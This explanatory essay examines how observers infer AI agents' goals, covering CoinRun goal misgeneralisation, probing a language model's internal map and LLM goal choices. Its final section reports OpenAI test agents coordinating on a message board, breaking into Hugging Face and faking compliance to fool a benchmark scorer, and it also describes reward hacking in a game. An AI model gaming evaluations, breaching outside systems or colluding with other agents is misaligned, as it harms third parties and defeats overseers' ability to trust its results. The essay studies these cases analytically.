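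This check only works if someone already suspects a particular goal. In a game where agents open chests with keys, the researchers found it hard to define the suspected goal, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying. The levels designed to separate opening chests from collecting keys had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys there was probably giving too much weight to collecting them.

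### The odds in the training levels

Suppose an observer watches a CoinRun agent and considers two possible goals for it, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. Because the designers rewarded only the coin, the observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the coin. All probabilities in this example are invented.

Both goals lead to the same run in a training level, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1, and they are still 9 to 1 after 100,000 levels. The successful runs are good evidence that the agent is competent, which may also make the observer feel surer about its goal, but they are no evidence of which of the two goals it has.

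Now suppose the coin is moved away from the right-hand end. An agent that seeks the coin might still run past it with probability 0.05, because of an occasional mistake, while one that seeks the right-hand end would do so with probability 0.9. If the agent runs past the coin, the odds in favor of the coin as its goal become 9 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.9, or 1 to 2. If it does so again in a second level, they become 1 to 36. Two levels with the coin moved are enough to reverse a conclusion that 100,000 ordinary levels did not change.

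The figure of 0.9 suits a level where the coin is well off the agent's route. In real test levels, an agent often picks up the coin just because it is on the route. To measure how often this happens, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, wrote a program that moved right, jumping or ducking at random. The program got the coin in 55.50% of levels. An agent they had trained in the usual way got it in 59.13%, and they suggest the agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding obstacles.

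With these figures, an agent that doesn't care about the coin misses it in about 45% of levels. One miss would lower the odds that the agent wants the coin from 9 to 1 to about even, and a second would lower them to about 1 to 9. Each coin the agent picked up would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.7. The observer would still reach the right answer, but would need more levels and have to count the coins the agent collected as well as those it missed.

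A single level can also be much more informative than the average. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, the trained agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall until time runs out, with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent whose goal was the coin would have had plenty of time to go back.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the agent's goal. Their algorithm used 50 levels with displaced coins, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals that matched the training data. A person then chose the right goal after looking at one picture illustrating each. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is weak evidence that the method works in general, because the algorithm is proprietary, some of the researchers worked for the company behind it, and they tested it on one game. But it illustrates the observer's problem, since the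 algorithm could identify the two possible goals but a person had to say which one the designers had meant.

### One agent, two answers

Even "reaching the right-hand end" did not quite describe Langosco and colleagues' agents. Each agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The two learn together, and the critic's estimates help train the actor. The researchers found that these estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin did not clearly change them.

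They then changed the game so that the character could pass through the end wall. The critic still gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor's behaviour had matched those estimates, the character would have stayed there or come back, but it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

"Reach the wall" therefore describes the critic better, and "go right" describes the actor better. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film had to decide which of two shapes was responsible for a movement, and the same question arises here between two parts of one program. "Go right" is also a strange goal because no outcome would ever complete it, so it sounds more like a rule for moving.

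### Run right, jump at obstacles

According to the device hypothesis, the agent pursues no goal and follows a fixed rule, such as "run right, jump at obstacles". A program following this rule runs past displaced coins as reliably as one that seeks the right-hand end, so the observer's test can't distinguish the two.

Suppose the observer also considers the rule, and initially thinks it as likely as the right-hand end. After two displaced coins, the observer has nearly ruled out the coin as the goal, but has learned nothing about whether the agent has a goal. A level with a dead end could test this, if the agent had to go back to the left before it could reach the right-hand end and the coin next to it. Suppose an agent with either goal would turn back with probability 0.8, and an agent that follows the rule with probability 0.05.

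| What the observer has seen | Seeks the coin | Seeks the right-hand end | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of training levels | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| One displaced coin passed | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Two displaced coins passed | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| The same, then the agent turns back at a dead end | 3% | 92% | 6% |
| The same, but the agent stays stuck at the dead end | 0.5% | 17% | 82% |

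*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a real agent that followed such a rule. It had to reach a target in the top right corner of a small grid without stepping into lava, and neither the target nor the lava moved during training. The agent was a decision tree, a chain of simple tests that a person can read. It had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. An observer who saw it succeed might have wrongly concluded that it wanted to reach the target or, if more suspicious, the corner. Agents like those in CoinRun are neural networks, which people can't read this way, so an observer usually has to judge them from their behaviour.

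### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this judgment into a calculation. They start from Dennett's idea that people describe a system in whichever way works better, and leave out the design stance for simplicity. They call a system a "device" if an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" if the observer describes it by what it tries to achieve. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of numbers that makes up its mechanism.

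The calculation considers many possible rules and many possible goals. For each rule, it works out how probable the observed behaviour would be and multiplies this by the rule's prior probability. Adding up the results gives M(device), the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device. Doing the same for the goals gives M(agent). If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

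P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and usually took one of the best steps towards it, making mistakes at an unknown rate.

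The table gives the negative logarithm of M for several paths. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and each difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
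| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The slow path still favours an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would have been unlikely to get there. The rule "turn right at a wall" explains the wall-following path far better than any of the four goals, though someone might think the triangle wants to avoid walls.

The result depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent never changes its goal, the path fitted a device better than an agent (64.5 against 92.1, where lower is better). When they allowed changes of goal, as Baker and colleagues had done, the agent's figure fell to 30.3, so the same path fitted an agent better. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of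 dependence and call their probability subjective.

Langosco and colleagues built this calculation into their definition of goal misgeneralisation. The agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its behaviour there must fit an agent better than a device. They tested the definition on handmade paths in a small grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's former location was an agent's, but only 6.7% for a path that moved at random until it met a memorised route.

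They did not run the calculation on the CoinRun agents, and they say that it quickly becomes intractable in complicated environments. Calling those agents goal-directed therefore depends on a more informal judgment that the agents coped competently with levels they had never seen. This is reasonable, since the levels varied a lot. But Orseau and colleagues would count a short rule about running right and jumping as a device, and nobody has shown that their test would classify the CoinRun agents as agents instead.

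### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal instead of sorting systems into two groups. Like Dennett, they treat a goal as worth attributing if it helps to predict what the system does. They represent the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number, and measure how much better U predicts the system's choices than random guessing would. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

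max over β of the average of [ln P(action | U, β) − ln(1/n)]

P is the softmax rule with determinism parameter β. The calculation uses whichever β best predicts the behaviour, so a clumsy agent can still get a positive score. If there are several choices, the score is the sum over all of them.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time is best fit by a β of about 0.69. The average log-probability of its choices is −0.50, and guessing would give −0.69, so its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

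In the CoinRun training levels, the coin and the right-hand end would predict an agent's behaviour equally well, so their scores would differ only once the coin had moved. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest that a true goal might be one that continues to predict behaviour when circumstances change. Even that would not rule out the device hypothesis, because they compare a goal with random behaviour, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with fixed rules. A program that followed "run right, jump at obstacles" would score highly for the right-hand end, since this goal predicts its movements much better than chance.

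The goal that best predicts behaviour may also differ from the one that produced it. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best way for an agent to reach a target area next to a cliff, and enlarged the area from one square to four. As the area grew, the score for the goal of reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. They also searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, and its score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its path better than the goal the researchers had used to produce it, which was to reach any square in the area.

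### When more observation doesn't help

Moving the coin helped because the two goals then led to different behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even an observer who watched an agent in every possible situation could not narrow its goals down to one without knowing how rational the agent is.

They split an agent into a reward function, which gives what it values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of its skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that leads from one to the other. An observer who knew exactly what the CoinRun agent would do in every level could still describe it in any of these ways:

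- It wants to go right, and plans well.
- It wants to avoid going right, and always picks the worst available action.
- It wants nothing, and would make the same moves whatever it wanted.
- It wants to make exactly the moves it makes, and takes whatever is rewarding at that moment.

The third description restates the device hypothesis. People find the second and fourth absurd, but preferring simpler explanations does little to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The second description is hardly longer than the first, because turning a good planner into the worst possible one and reversing the reward each take little more than a minus sign. The third and fourth can both be built from the behaviour with a few short instructions. Every description must contain enough information to produce the behaviour,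 so these two are among the simplest that fit.

They also argue that a sensible description of a person would be longer than these, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This argument is informal and probably weaker for a game agent. The problem of the reversed goal applies to both people and game agents, but only if the descriptions are written in a programming language in which such reversals are short.

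People still agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that no amount of observation could supply these assumptions. The principle of efficient action is plausibly one of them. An observer who applies it never considers that the circle jumping over the barrier might be trying to avoid the large circle and failing every time.

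In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study an observer who has unlimited data but a mistaken model of how the agent chooses. They call a model robust to a mistake if the observer still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks all ways of behaving in the same order. A model in which the agent behaves perfectly is not robust in this sense, while the softmax rule is robust to some mistakes.

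*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that an observer who uses the softmax rule with the wrong β will still rank ways of behaving correctly. If the agent's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer just infers rewards twice as large as the true ones. The rule also identifies the best action correctly when the agent's mistakes don't follow the softmax pattern, as long as every action has some chance of occurring and the best one is always the most frequent. It can fail when an agent regularly takes a worse action more often than the best one.

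Suppose a CoinRun agent does seek the coin but can recognise one only beside a wall. It would run past nearly every coin in the open. The observer in the worked example allows only for occasional slips, so each level in which the agent runs past the coin divides the odds that it seeks the coin by 18. After ten such levels, the odds are about 400 billion to 1 that its goal is the right-hand end. More levels like these would only make the observer more certain of the wrong answer. Putting a coin beside a wall in the middle of a level would reveal the mistake, but only to an observer who had thought of this blind spot.

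In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far behaviour can depart from the observer's model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit. This is more useful in practice, since every model of human choice is wrong to some degree.

### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They say a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

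Their main reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just not to be hungry. It may want the cheese now or want to claim it for later. Adding a condition to any goal gives a slightly different goal, and the researcher has to decide which to test.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since the networks only sorted points into two groups and didn't act on anything. It suggests that it is hard to tell from raw weights what a network has learned,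 but not that other methods would fail.

The best reply accepts much of this. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. By their method, any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation is perfectly directed towards its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would be pointless. But a measurement that depends on a choice of standard can still be objective once someone has made that choice. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, and people who agree on that will get the same answer. Likewise, two researchers who use the same outcomes, alternatives and test situations should agree about which goal best predicts an agent's behaviour, and the agent's behaviour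 in new situations can show that they are both wrong.

This also makes the problem of detail more manageable. "Wants the coin" and "wants the coin at the end" are different goals because they lead to different behaviour when the coin moves. Likewise, "reach the wall" and "go right" led to different behaviour when the wall became passable. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation an observer cares about, either will do. Brown and Young's results are the strongest support for this reply. Their scores correctly predicted most choices between pairs of objects left out of the fitting, which would be hard to explain if the agents' preferences existed only in the researchers' description of them.

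Predictive success doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, however, because an agent that wanted the opposite and always failed to get it would make the same choices. It also doesn't show that the agents represent their goals internally. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings, so the disagreement is partly about the word "objective".

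Their objection about groups of agents is harder to answer. MacDermott and colleagues' mouse is alone with the cheese, but if a second mouse wants it too, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To work out what one mouse wants, an observer has to consider what that mouse expects its rival to do, including what it thinks the rival expects of it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the known methods for such problems soon require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

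## A language model in a grid world: separating goals from beliefs and ability

The imagined CoinRun agent that could recognise coins only beside a wall shows that observers can go wrong by assuming an agent sees what they see. This assumption is especially doubtful for a language model, which has to build its picture of a scene from text. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to test the assumption in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by studying a model's behaviour together with its internal activity.

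The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. At every turn it received an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and a text map with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It reasoned in writing and then moved up, down, left or right. The maps were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to full mazes. The researchers made ten maps for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the agent ten times on each map.

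The researchers used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes, then marked each move as right or wrong. The agent made the right move 97.3% of the time on the smallest maps and 78.7% on the largest. Walls affected its accuracy more than map size did. It made no wrong moves in open rooms, but a third of its moves in full mazes were wrong.

Rotating the maps, reflecting them or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. An agent with a habit like "go right" should have done worse on some of these versions, so this is decent evidence that the agent was responding to where the goal was. But this result doesn't explain the wrong moves.

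### One step up

Suppose the agent (A) has to reach the goal (G) in the small grid on the left. There is also a key (K), which opens nothing.

```
True map       Agent's map
K _ _ _        K _ _ _
_ # # _        _ # # _
A _ _ G        A _ # G
```

The agent steps up. On the true map, this is a poor way to reach the goal, because the direct route takes three steps and any route that starts by going up takes at least five. Under the maze model's softmax rule with a β of 2, the probability of stepping up is about 0.018 for an agent heading for the goal and about 0.98 for one heading for the key.

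An observer who starts out 90% sure that the agent wants the goal, and otherwise expects it to want the key, will be only 14% sure of the goal after this step. If the map has no key, the observer might instead compare the goal with aimless wandering, which leads up half the time. If wandering also started at 10%, the observer's confidence in the goal would drop to 24%. The observer would mostly attribute the same step to a different goal in the first case and to no goal in the second.

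Suppose the agent has misread the map and thinks there is a wall just before the goal, as on the right. On that map, the shortest route goes up and around, so stepping up is efficient. If the observer with the key on the map gives this mistake a 20% chance, the probability that the agent wants the goal rises from 14% to 66%.

The principle of efficient action still holds in this example, but the observer has to judge efficiency by the agent's own map. Removing the key would help to decide between the explanations, since an agent that still goes up can't be after the key.

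Arghal and colleagues found that keys attract the agent even when it doesn't need them. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door.

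### Knowing the goal but not the map

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of getting the best average result. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. The AI has correctly learned these effects and how they relate to blood pressure.

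Doctors then want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. One causal model that fits all the earlier data implies that A will work for 80% of these patients and B for 20%. Another fits the data equally well but implies 40% for A and 80% for B. The AI will choose A if it has learned the first model and B if it has learned the second, and we can't tell from its past choices which it has learned.

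Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can use past behaviour to rule out a choice. Roughly, it helps if the new circumstances were already common in the old setting. They assume the agent chooses perfectly according to its own model, so an agent that also makes mistakes in choosing would be even harder to predict.

### Reading the model's map

Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to read the agent's map from the language model's internal activity. They used *probes*, small classifiers that learn to recover some fact from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Their main probe took the activity from just before the model began to reason, together with the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was in that square. Doing this for every square produced a decoded map.

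The probe identified around 70% of squares correctly, and nearly 76% on maps 11 squares wide. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39% on those maps. The decoded maps showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right place, usually spread over several neighbouring squares, but many walls were missing or wrong.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded one, with 88.4% on maps with few walls and 37.4% in full mazes. They conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

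This is plausible, but the decoded map also makes some good moves look wrong. The published percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 moves on the largest maps:

| | Right on decoded map | Wrong on decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right on true map | 66 | 13 |
| Wrong on true map | 13 | 8 |

The decoded map explains 13 wrong moves that the true map doesn't, but it fails to explain 13 of the right ones, so overall it explains the agent's behaviour no better than the true map. If the probe had recovered the map the agent was using, the decoded map should have explained more moves than the true one.

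Arghal and colleagues attribute this partly to having to pick one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they considered several likely positions for each, they could explain more moves than the true map could. But the more positions they allow, the more likely any given move is to fit one of them. They don't report how often a randomly chosen wrong move would count as explained under either method. Misperception is a plausible explanation for many of the wrong moves, but we can't tell from these figures how many it explains.

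Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5% from activity after it, compared with 25% for guessing. From the earlier activity, it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing each move separately would succeed 0.1% of the time, but that is a low bar because routes often continue in the same direction. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The model seems to have a rough plan before it reasons, and its activity afterward contains more information about the next move and less about the map.

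### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer did change the move, but doing this at the words that describe the map is much like giving the model a different map to read. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent acts on the information the probe decoded.

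*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides better causal evidence, from programming. The researchers gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model, two to four steps to program, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) whose output seemed to encode the next step. When they copied this output into a run in another programming language, the model carried out the same step about 87% of the time, using different code.

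This looks more like a goal than a memorised sequence of words, since the model reached the same result by different means. But the prompt had listed the steps, and another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches. Blocking the 122 heads' access to the task also left performance largely intact, while doing the same to a wider set of 250 heads reduced it sharply. So the 122 heads can carry the information, but the model has other ways to get it. Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that models of this size don't reliably keep pursuing a step when they meet an unexpected obstacle. In the jumping-circle experiments, researchers treated adjustment to obstacles as the main sign of a goal.

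Researchers can also look for beliefs without examining the model's internals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes that if a model acts as though it holds a belief, a single number representing that belief should predict its answers to many questions. If no such number exists, attributing the belief to the model does little to help predict its answers.

A grid world suits all these methods because the agent can see everything and has one stated goal, and an algorithm can work out the best moves. When Arghal and colleagues hid most of the map until the agent came near, both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The researchers couldn't separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness in this version, so they left it out of the main study. A model helping someone plan a holiday is usually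 in a similar position, with missing information, several aims and no agreed best next step.

### Ability and cost

Even an agent with the right map may fail because it can't do what the task requires. A mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

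goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. A model that could reach 18 cm but builds 17 cm scores 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring and could reach only 16.5 cm scores 1 if it builds to that height, even though its tower is shorter.

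To estimate ability, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In the tower task, the model has to measure blocks with a ruler that is off by about 10%, with no limit on the number of measurements. They first asked each model to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the whole task with errors of that size to estimate how tall a tower the model should be able to build.

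They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Besides the tower task, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers while random events disrupted a fifth of their actions, and do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and scored very high on the task with disruptions, though none of the models did it perfectly.

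The clearest shortfall was in measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. The researchers checked whether longer conversations explained the drop only in the Gemini models, where they didn't explain most of it. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

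Everitt and colleagues' score covers only the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and extra measurements would work against that aim. The models may therefore have skipped measurements for this reason, rather than because they didn't much want a tall tower.

An observer who misjudges how hard it is for an agent to move can also misjudge which of two things it prefers, as with the agent whose weakness made one trip harder than it looked. This can happen even when the observer measures every distance correctly. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes simulated agents that collected objects in a grid. Most had a penalty of 0.01 per move, but a fifth had a penalty of 0.5 and generally went to the closest object. Suppose an agent's favourite object is worth 0.9 and lies ten steps away, while another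 is worth 0.3 and lies two steps away. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, the favourite is the better choice (0.80 against 0.28). With a penalty of 0.1, the nearer object is better (0.10 against −0.10). An observer who sees the agent take the nearer object and assumes a penalty of 0.01 will conclude that it is worth at most 0.08 less than the favourite, and quite possibly more than the favourite, when it is actually worth 0.6 less.

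### Goals that people wouldn't choose

In the grid and block tasks, the prompt gave the model its goal. When a model chooses its own goal, an observer depends more on prior expectations, and most people's expectations come from experience with other people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the goal choices of 175 people with those of five models, each run 50 times.

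The task was a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, which had either two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Afterwards, the player took a surprise test on all six. The table gives the averages, including those for Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
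|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Right recipe during the game | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Right recipe in the test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

People tended to explore, learn the recipes one after another, and then practise them in turn. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept using it, so it did well in the game and badly in the test. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That label attributes a goal to the model, but a rule like "repeat what worked" would produce the same choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its potion just as often while almost always getting the recipe wrong, so something else must explain its repetition.

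Suppose an observer sees a player choose the same potion ten more times in a row. If players repeat their last choice 54% of the time, as people do on average, and each choice is independent, the chance of this is about 0.2%. The observer would reasonably suspect that the player especially likes that potion. At GPT-5's repeat rate of 93%, the chance is about 48%, so the same run hardly needs a special liking to explain it.

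A second problem resembles Woodward's question about the bear and the left side of the stage. In every run, Claude chose the first potion on the list most often, even though the researchers varied which potion came first. An observer who thought Claude liked the green potion would predict the wrong choice when another potion came first. But in a different game, where players filled nets with one kind of sea animal, Claude usually stuck to the same animal even though the order of the options changed every turn. Claude may choose by position at first and then stick with that choice.

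The models played a text version of the game while people played on a website, but this doesn't seem to explain the differences between them. GPT-5.4 played on a copy of the website and still differed from people on nearly every measure. Asking models to act like student participants also had little effect. But the game is artificial and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these results may not carry over to the choices models make in ordinary use.

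Human expectations would have worked fairly well for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which repeated its choices and favoured easy potions about as often as people did. But when asked to reason step by step, it repeated its last choice only 30% of the time. So expectations based on a model's own past behaviour can also fail when the prompt changes.

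## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: disputed motives of AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Why the agents did this mattered much more than why GPT-5 kept brewing the same potion. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

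These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. An agent here is one run of a model on one task. Its transcript records its actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting.

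### Answers or the scorer

Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. The task was unintentionally impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs in the benchmark.

Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked.

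The agents had already found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags. As with the walk to the empty fridge, an observer who assumes that the agents knew this can't make sense of the attack. Given what the agents believed, records of other runs on the same benchmark were worth having because they might show how the scorer made its decisions.

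Wijk and colleagues used a language model to search the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and tag every motive it found in their reasoning.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
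| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two tags, so the tags hardly separate the two explanations. The language model also assigned each agent a main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent may want the record of another run for reasons other than copying a solution. They also had no time to check the classifications closely.

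Even the figure of 97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because these agents had been reading a message board full of talk about the scorer and might well have mentioned it whatever their goal was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent interested in the scorer would mention it 99% of the time, and one interested only in solutions would mention it 90% of the time. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, a mention would raise the probability that the agent was interested in the scorer from 50% to only about 52%.

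The agents' activity before the attack is better evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that from the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board went into ways of fooling the evaluation. Many agents were also already very confident that their tasks were impossible. An agent that believes this has more reason to find out what the scorer checks than to look for a solution. The aim of learning what the scorer checks therefore better explains the attack as a whole, though it may not explain every agent's actions.

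The two explanations also predict different behaviour. Suppose an agent finds one file of worked solutions and another with the scorer's code, and has time to open only one. It should open the solutions if it wants answers, and the code if it wants to understand the scorer. Telling the agents that the scorer checks only the flag would be a worse test, because both kinds of agent could then hand in the flag and stop.

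No one has reported such an experiment, and it would now be difficult to run. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues could not query and OpenAI says it has deactivated. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The end of the attack doesn't settle the question either, because although interest in Hugging Face fell after the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, many of the runs had ended by then, including those of all the main coordinators.

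Both explanations describe a means of getting a passing score, but OpenAI describes the agents' goal as "solving the evaluation tasks". Trying to solve a task and trying to pass it usually lead to the same behaviour when the task is possible, like going for the coin and going to the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun, but can lead to different behaviour when it is impossible. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness. After some early attempts to find valid solutions, many of them spent days trying to make it look as though they had used that weakness. This fits the goal of passing much better than the goal of solving the task.

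### One agent, the group, the model or its training

Heider and Simmel's viewers agreed that the triangle was moving the door, but it is harder to say who or what was trying to fool the scorer in the Hugging Face break-in.

Hugging Face at first blamed "an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It didn't yet know whose agent it was. The description of a single agent leaves out the cooperation between hundreds of agents, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked or wrecked their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked.

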